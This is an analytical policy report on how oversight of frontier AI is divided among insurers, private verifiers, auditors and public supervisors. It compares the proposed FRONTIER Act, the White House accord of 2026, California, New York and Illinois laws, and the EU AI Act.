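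For the remaining risk, Weil proposes continuing public oversight, requiring insurers to disclose their assessments, and holding them liable for false ones. He also wants courts to award large punitive damages after near misses. He suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this might lead rival developers to monitor each other and develop safety technology together.

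Liability itself is also a problem, because an insurer pays only when the developer is liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that victims generally have to prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. Insurers can therefore save money by helping developers win lawsuits, without making any model safer. Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

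Trout would make insurance compulsory only for the few developers at the frontier and only for specified catastrophes, with cover of $2 billion or more. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through their subsidiaries. Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide this cover, he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers wouldn't form one, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

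A mutual would create a single insurer, whereas Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues that a single insurer would have more reason to pay for safety research that helps every developer, just as an insurer that covers a whole street gains more when one homeowner's fireproofing also protects the neighbours. The drawback is that developers would own the insurer that oversees them. But because they would also pay for each other's accidents, they might want it to be strict, much as nuclear companies had a reason to want honest inspections of each other.

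Other ways of raising money could raise the limit on coverage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular payments but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The government could also promise to pay for losses above a certain amount. But COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Trout (2024) observes that governments can't pay for existential disasters either. Insurers could plausibly become good judges of accidents costing up to a few billion dollars, but somebody else would have to watch for the worst ones and would need legal power to act before the harm occurred.

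### The case for public supervisors

Wills and others who favour direct supervision think this power belongs with officials who know the developers well. Leicht defends the government's role in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, though he would allow private governance alongside it. He argues that private certification mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. Investors and officials scrutinised the credit-rating agencies only after the financial crisis, and a similar delay with AI could do much more harm. Only the government has the authority to intervene earlier. On this view, an agency with moderate expertise and legal powers may be more useful than a highly expert evaluator who can only write a report.

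Critics doubt that the agency would be even moderately expert. Mueller and Yoo cite private salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which an American agency could hardly match. In 2025 Ball credited the British and American safety institutes with hiring well, but the American centre has since lost staff. The British institute is evidence that a government can build an expert team if it pays for one. Private schemes would also need some public experts to license the private bodies.

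The objection that governments make rules too slowly applies less to supervisors than to fixed rules. After ChatGPT, officials had to redraft the AI Act because it was legislation, whereas a supervisor who notices a new danger can ask a company to deal with it that week. This faster process gives the public less warning of what supervisors will demand and fewer chances to object.

Political control is a more serious problem. Ball argues that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. Lawyers, for example, might push for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to review an AI model's legal advice. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also notes that Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support its work.

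Limiting the supervisors to catastrophic risks would partly address this, because lawyers gain little from an agency that can act only on biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It wouldn't protect the agency from a president who wanted to help or punish a particular developer. Ball's licensing commission has a similar weakness, since he suggests giving seats to the White House science adviser and presidential appointees. Competing private bodies would make it harder for a president to control every audit, but anyone who controlled the commission could still threaten all their licences.

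### Who is able, and who has the right?

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. A trial could show whether AI verifiers become more lenient when their clients choose them, as pollution auditors did in Gujarat. If one large state required $1 billion of insurance cover, it would soon be clear whether insurers would sell it. It is harder to learn whether developers on the verge of a breakthrough would ignore the threat of lawsuits, because few companies have been in that position and developers have good reason to say they would act responsibly.

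Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. If CAISI hired and kept 500 of the country's best evaluators, the technical gap would mostly close, and Hadfield and Freedman would lose much of their reason for using private verifiers. Weil could no longer say that officials were unable to police verifiers. But Ball could still object to a central regulator, because he thinks a legislature, not an agency, should weigh the benefits of AI against the interests of the people it threatens.

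Even if IVOs turned out to be excellent judges of risk, a supporter of public supervision could let them run the tests and still insist that an official decide whether to stop a release. People can't vote out an IVO, and they would want to hold somebody responsible for that decision.

Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a model had a 0.1% chance of killing a million people and would very probably speed up the search for new medicines. Experts would have nothing more to learn about the risk, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept it. Mueller and Yoo would let participants in a standards body negotiate a general rule for such cases, provided the process was open. Hadfield and Freedman would leave the rule to an elected government. Mandatory insurance would turn part of the decision into a price, but a legislature would first have to choose how much cover to require.

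A government that has to act before the evidence is in must rely on both predictions and value judgments. Ball worries that a single bad court ruling could set American AI back by months while China catches up, and Mueller and Yoo worry that early rules would lock in poor methods. Leicht worries more about a release that nobody has the power to stop. The writers disagree partly because they make different predictions, which events may eventually test. They also differ about which mistake would be worse, and a legislature has to take a position on that even if it decides to wait.

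## How do current laws and agreements divide the oversight of frontier AI?

As of December 2026, the rules a frontier developer has to follow depend on where it does business. The European Union supervises developers directly, and California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. The US government relies on a voluntary agreement with six companies. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of the state law with a national system.

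### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Its other sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

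The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier adds its own duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
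| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire an IVO to assess its safety continuously |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The bill defines these, roughly, as foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons, commit crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

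A developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier, so a company that spent $30 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest one. It wouldn't need a framework or an auditor, even if its staff were using a very dangerous model internally.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from an overzealous regulator. But if more efficient training cut the computing needed for a dangerous model from 2 × 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁵, the model would fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring it back in.

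The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This standard gives private bodies a decision that Hadfield and Freedman would leave to an elected government. If an IVO expected a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and simply compared expected values, it could accept almost a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Many people would consider that reckless, particularly since the developer and its customers would get much of the benefit while strangers bore much of the risk. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

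### Who would choose and check the IVOs?

Developers would hire their own auditors and IVOs. A developer and its auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the audit's results. For IVOs, the bill leaves the details to the Under Secretary, who could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. A developer could presumably still replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one when their contract ended.

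Other provisions would make it harder to hide a bad result. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have to give the IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the report would have to describe any important limits on that access. If the public version looked too heavily redacted, the Under Secretary could review the redactions. METR had no such legal rights when it assessed Anthropic.

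The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. If a different IVO did it, this would resemble the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require regular or random checks, so the value of these extra assessments would depend on how often the Under Secretary ordered them.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some limit on liability is probably necessary, because no evaluator could pay for the damage from a catastrophe and few would accept the work without some protection. But this limit means an IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, whereas the insurers in Weil's plan would risk their own money.

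The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This exception rewards honest warnings, but it could also lead IVOs to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, making it hard for officials to pick out the serious ones.

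The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs were licensed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry. Congress would therefore have a source of information other than the official who licensed the IVOs.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also do this without waiting for an IVO, and to developers in any tier.

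A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary could issue one on preliminary evidence, and could do so without warning the developer if the danger left no time for a warning. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings to renew it. Courts could review a final order but could block a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to 10 years in prison.

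These powers wouldn't cover a danger that was serious but not imminent. If an IVO found that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse were inadequate, but saw no sign of an attack, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the developer would have to pass this opinion on to the Under Secretary. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the IVO's advice, though the Under Secretary's rules might in some circumstances.

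Emergency orders would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to restrict a model through export controls, as they did in June, would have to follow the new procedure and notify Congress if their reason was an imminent catastrophe. They could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

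The system would take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO received its licence that October, existing very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until spring 2029. The Secretary's emergency powers have no such delay, so the government might have to use them before it had any IVOs to advise it.

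### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
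2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies oversee their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses this comparison to support AI audits. It points out that accounting firms risk their reputations, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But that risk didn't stop the firm from approving them. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and the accord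 has no equivalent board.

The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or tell the auditor to ignore the most worrying risks. Desai's reading of the accord is right, though she runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications.

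Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI CEOs signed. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

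The accord mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, a reference that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls vague. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If self-regulation works best when companies expect stricter regulation as the alternative, a president who opposes new rules weakens it. Political donations may weaken it further. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation gives the public a reason to want a supervisor outside the White House, even though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a policy.

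Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

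The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check. That isn't necessarily bad, because auditors need time to learn how a developer works. A bigger problem is that they have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then keep the auditor waiting until summer.

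The accord came less than ten weeks after Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that a voluntary programme reduces demand for a law most when a whole industry joins, and the accord includes several of the leading developers. The timing could also reflect the summer's hacking incidents, which increased pressure to act. The reason for the timing will be easier to judge if the companies lobby for or against the FRONTIER Act in the next Congress.

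### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers write their own frameworks and assess their own models, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that regulating early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people in danger. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can use to check their claims and write better laws later.

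This approach relies on the state being able to verify what companies disclose. A frontier framework can look thorough to an official who cannot test the model, and SB 53 gives the state reports but no testing programme of its own. The Carnegie study itself says that California needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study also leaves California some difficult choices, such as how detailed the frameworks should be.

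This field is small. Of the study's 13 authors, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. These moves don't discredit their work, but an office that wants experts with no ties to developers or to their colleagues will have few candidates.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports the Illinois law alongside two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September.

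One of those California laws, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for IVOs by the start of 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Ball proposed much stronger protection for certified developers.

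A January version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency and requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers can tell officials which tests are feasible, but they also have a reason to recommend tests that their employers would pass.

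The other law, AB 1405, requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. California does not, but it is defining who can be one. The two laws could complement each other, because the same companies operate in both states and could use a California-approved auditor for the work Illinois requires. But Illinois would have to accept California's criteria, which don't exist yet.

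Other states are still experimenting. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs. It could provide useful evidence if the state assigned some verifiers, let companies choose the others, and compared their findings. But with so few IVOs, one careless verifier could distort the result.

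### What the federal bill would replace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of state laws this would affect. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules by suing developers that broke them, and could choose to receive the federal reports.

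The change could leave a temporary gap in oversight, because the clause that overrides state law has no start date of its own, while many of the federal duties begin a year or more after the bill becomes law. Developers might argue that they don't have to obey SB 53 in the meantime. California could reply that the clause bans only "new" obligations, and a court would have to decide.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California audit laws, saying they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The FRONTIER Act would address the complaint about separate systems, but the standards would be no more mature, and the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write the rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard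 to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

OpenAI supported both California laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, Xinhua reports. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would impose mandatory requirements, but it selects developers by computing power, revenue and spending rather than by what their models can do. A capability-based law would cover an efficient but dangerous model that fell below the computing threshold, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

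State laws on frontier AI are less useful as experiments than many other state laws, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If Illinois required safer cars, researchers could compare accidents there with accidents in Indiana. But if an Illinois audit leads a developer to fix a dangerous fault in its model, people in Indiana benefit too, so researchers can't make the same comparison.

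### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats general-purpose models differently from most other AI products by having the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervise their developers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

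Under the EU AI Act, developers still do much of the work of oversight. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it at the European Commission's invitation, with comments from companies, academics and other groups.

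The Act relies much more on companies and private bodies for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. The maker of a recruitment tool can usually assess its own product. If the product follows European technical standards, the law presumes it meets the requirements those standards cover. Private organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. A medical device often needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority designated to check products. Many notified bodies are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that checks its device.

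Oversight by notified bodies has failed in Europe before. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had reviewed the manufacturer's quality system, but the manufacturer hid the silicone during inspections. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later tightened its medical device rules, including by requiring unannounced inspections.

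The division broadly fits the advice from Stein and colleagues, who want more public involvement in more critical audits. A biased recruitment tool can do serious harm, but officials can study its decisions and order changes. A frontier model might help somebody start a pandemic, and evidence of that ability might include instructions for doing so. It makes sense for the Commission to keep oversight of frontier models for itself, provided it has staff who can do the tests.

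### Comparing the arrangements

The table shows who does each job. The state column covers California except where it mentions Illinois or New York.

| Function | FRONTIER Act | White House accord | State laws | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | A bill | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December | SB 53 in force; IVO criteria due by 2028 | Commission can test models and fine developers |
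| Setting the goal | Congress, but IVOs weigh benefits against risks | The White House and the companies | Legislatures | EU legislators |
| Writing the standard | Developers, above a federal minimum; IVOs propose their own tests | The companies | Developers | Independent experts, with comments from industry |
| Gathering evidence | Developers, auditors and IVOs | Developers and auditors | Developers, plus auditors in Illinois | Developers, with tests by the Commission if it wants them |
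| Judging the evidence | Auditors and IVOs | Auditors and board committees | Developers, plus auditors in Illinois | The Commission |
| Enforcing | Attorneys general; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Nobody outside the company | Attorneys general in California and New York | The Commission |
| Supervising the overseers | The Under Secretary and Congress's auditors | Nobody | A state agency, for IVOs and registered auditors | EU courts |

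Every arrangement except the accord leaves enforcement to public officials. The FRONTIER Act and California's laws also make a public body responsible for approving private verifiers. Governments keep these powers partly because American courts are wary of letting private bodies coerce people. This division also follows the advice of nearly everyone who has compared public regulation with private governance, including supporters of IVOs.

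Private bodies are increasingly gathering and judging evidence, at least in the United States. Illinois and the accord rely on outside auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would add IVOs. The EU has moved less in this direction for frontier models, because the Commission can judge the evidence itself and choose any outside experts it needs.

The differences matter most when somebody has to stop a release. Suppose a developer is about to sell a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, and its outside evaluator thinks the safeguards are inadequate. Under the accord, the evaluator would tell the company's board committee, which could delay the release or overrule the evaluator. Under SB 53, the developer could publish its own assessment and go ahead, though it could face penalties if it broke its published framework. The Commission could restrict the model's sale in the EU, but not in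 the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the release if the evidence showed an imminent catastrophic risk. A series of hospital attacks, each likely to injure 20 people, wouldn't count unless a single incident could injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

### Departures from the allocation tests

Stein and colleagues would have a public body choose the auditor for every critical audit. The FRONTIER Act and the accord let developers choose, even for the most dangerous models. Congress could fix this without changing much else in the bill, which already requires the Under Secretary to license every IVO. The Under Secretary could also assign an IVO to each developer for several years at a time and collect the fee.

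The same study recommends that officials take part directly in sensitive tests. The FRONTIER Act instead has the Under Secretary supervise private assessors. That requires fewer public staff, but it deprives officials of the experience they would need to recognise a poor assessment, as delegation did at the FAA. Officials could limit the problem by joining a few assessments each year.

Wills would give supervisors discretion to respond to whatever they found. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strongest powers for emergencies and makes them subject to deadlines and written reasons. By Rost's standards, these limits are good because a developer can see the case against it and challenge it. But they also mean the government can do little about a danger that grows steadily without ever seeming imminent. If each new model made an attack slightly easier, the Secretary might never be able to identify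 which one created the emergency.

The Under Secretary would also need technical staff, because before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to determine that every element of its plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Large developers would pay a fee under the bill, but it would cover only the cost of registering them. Congress would have to fund everything else.
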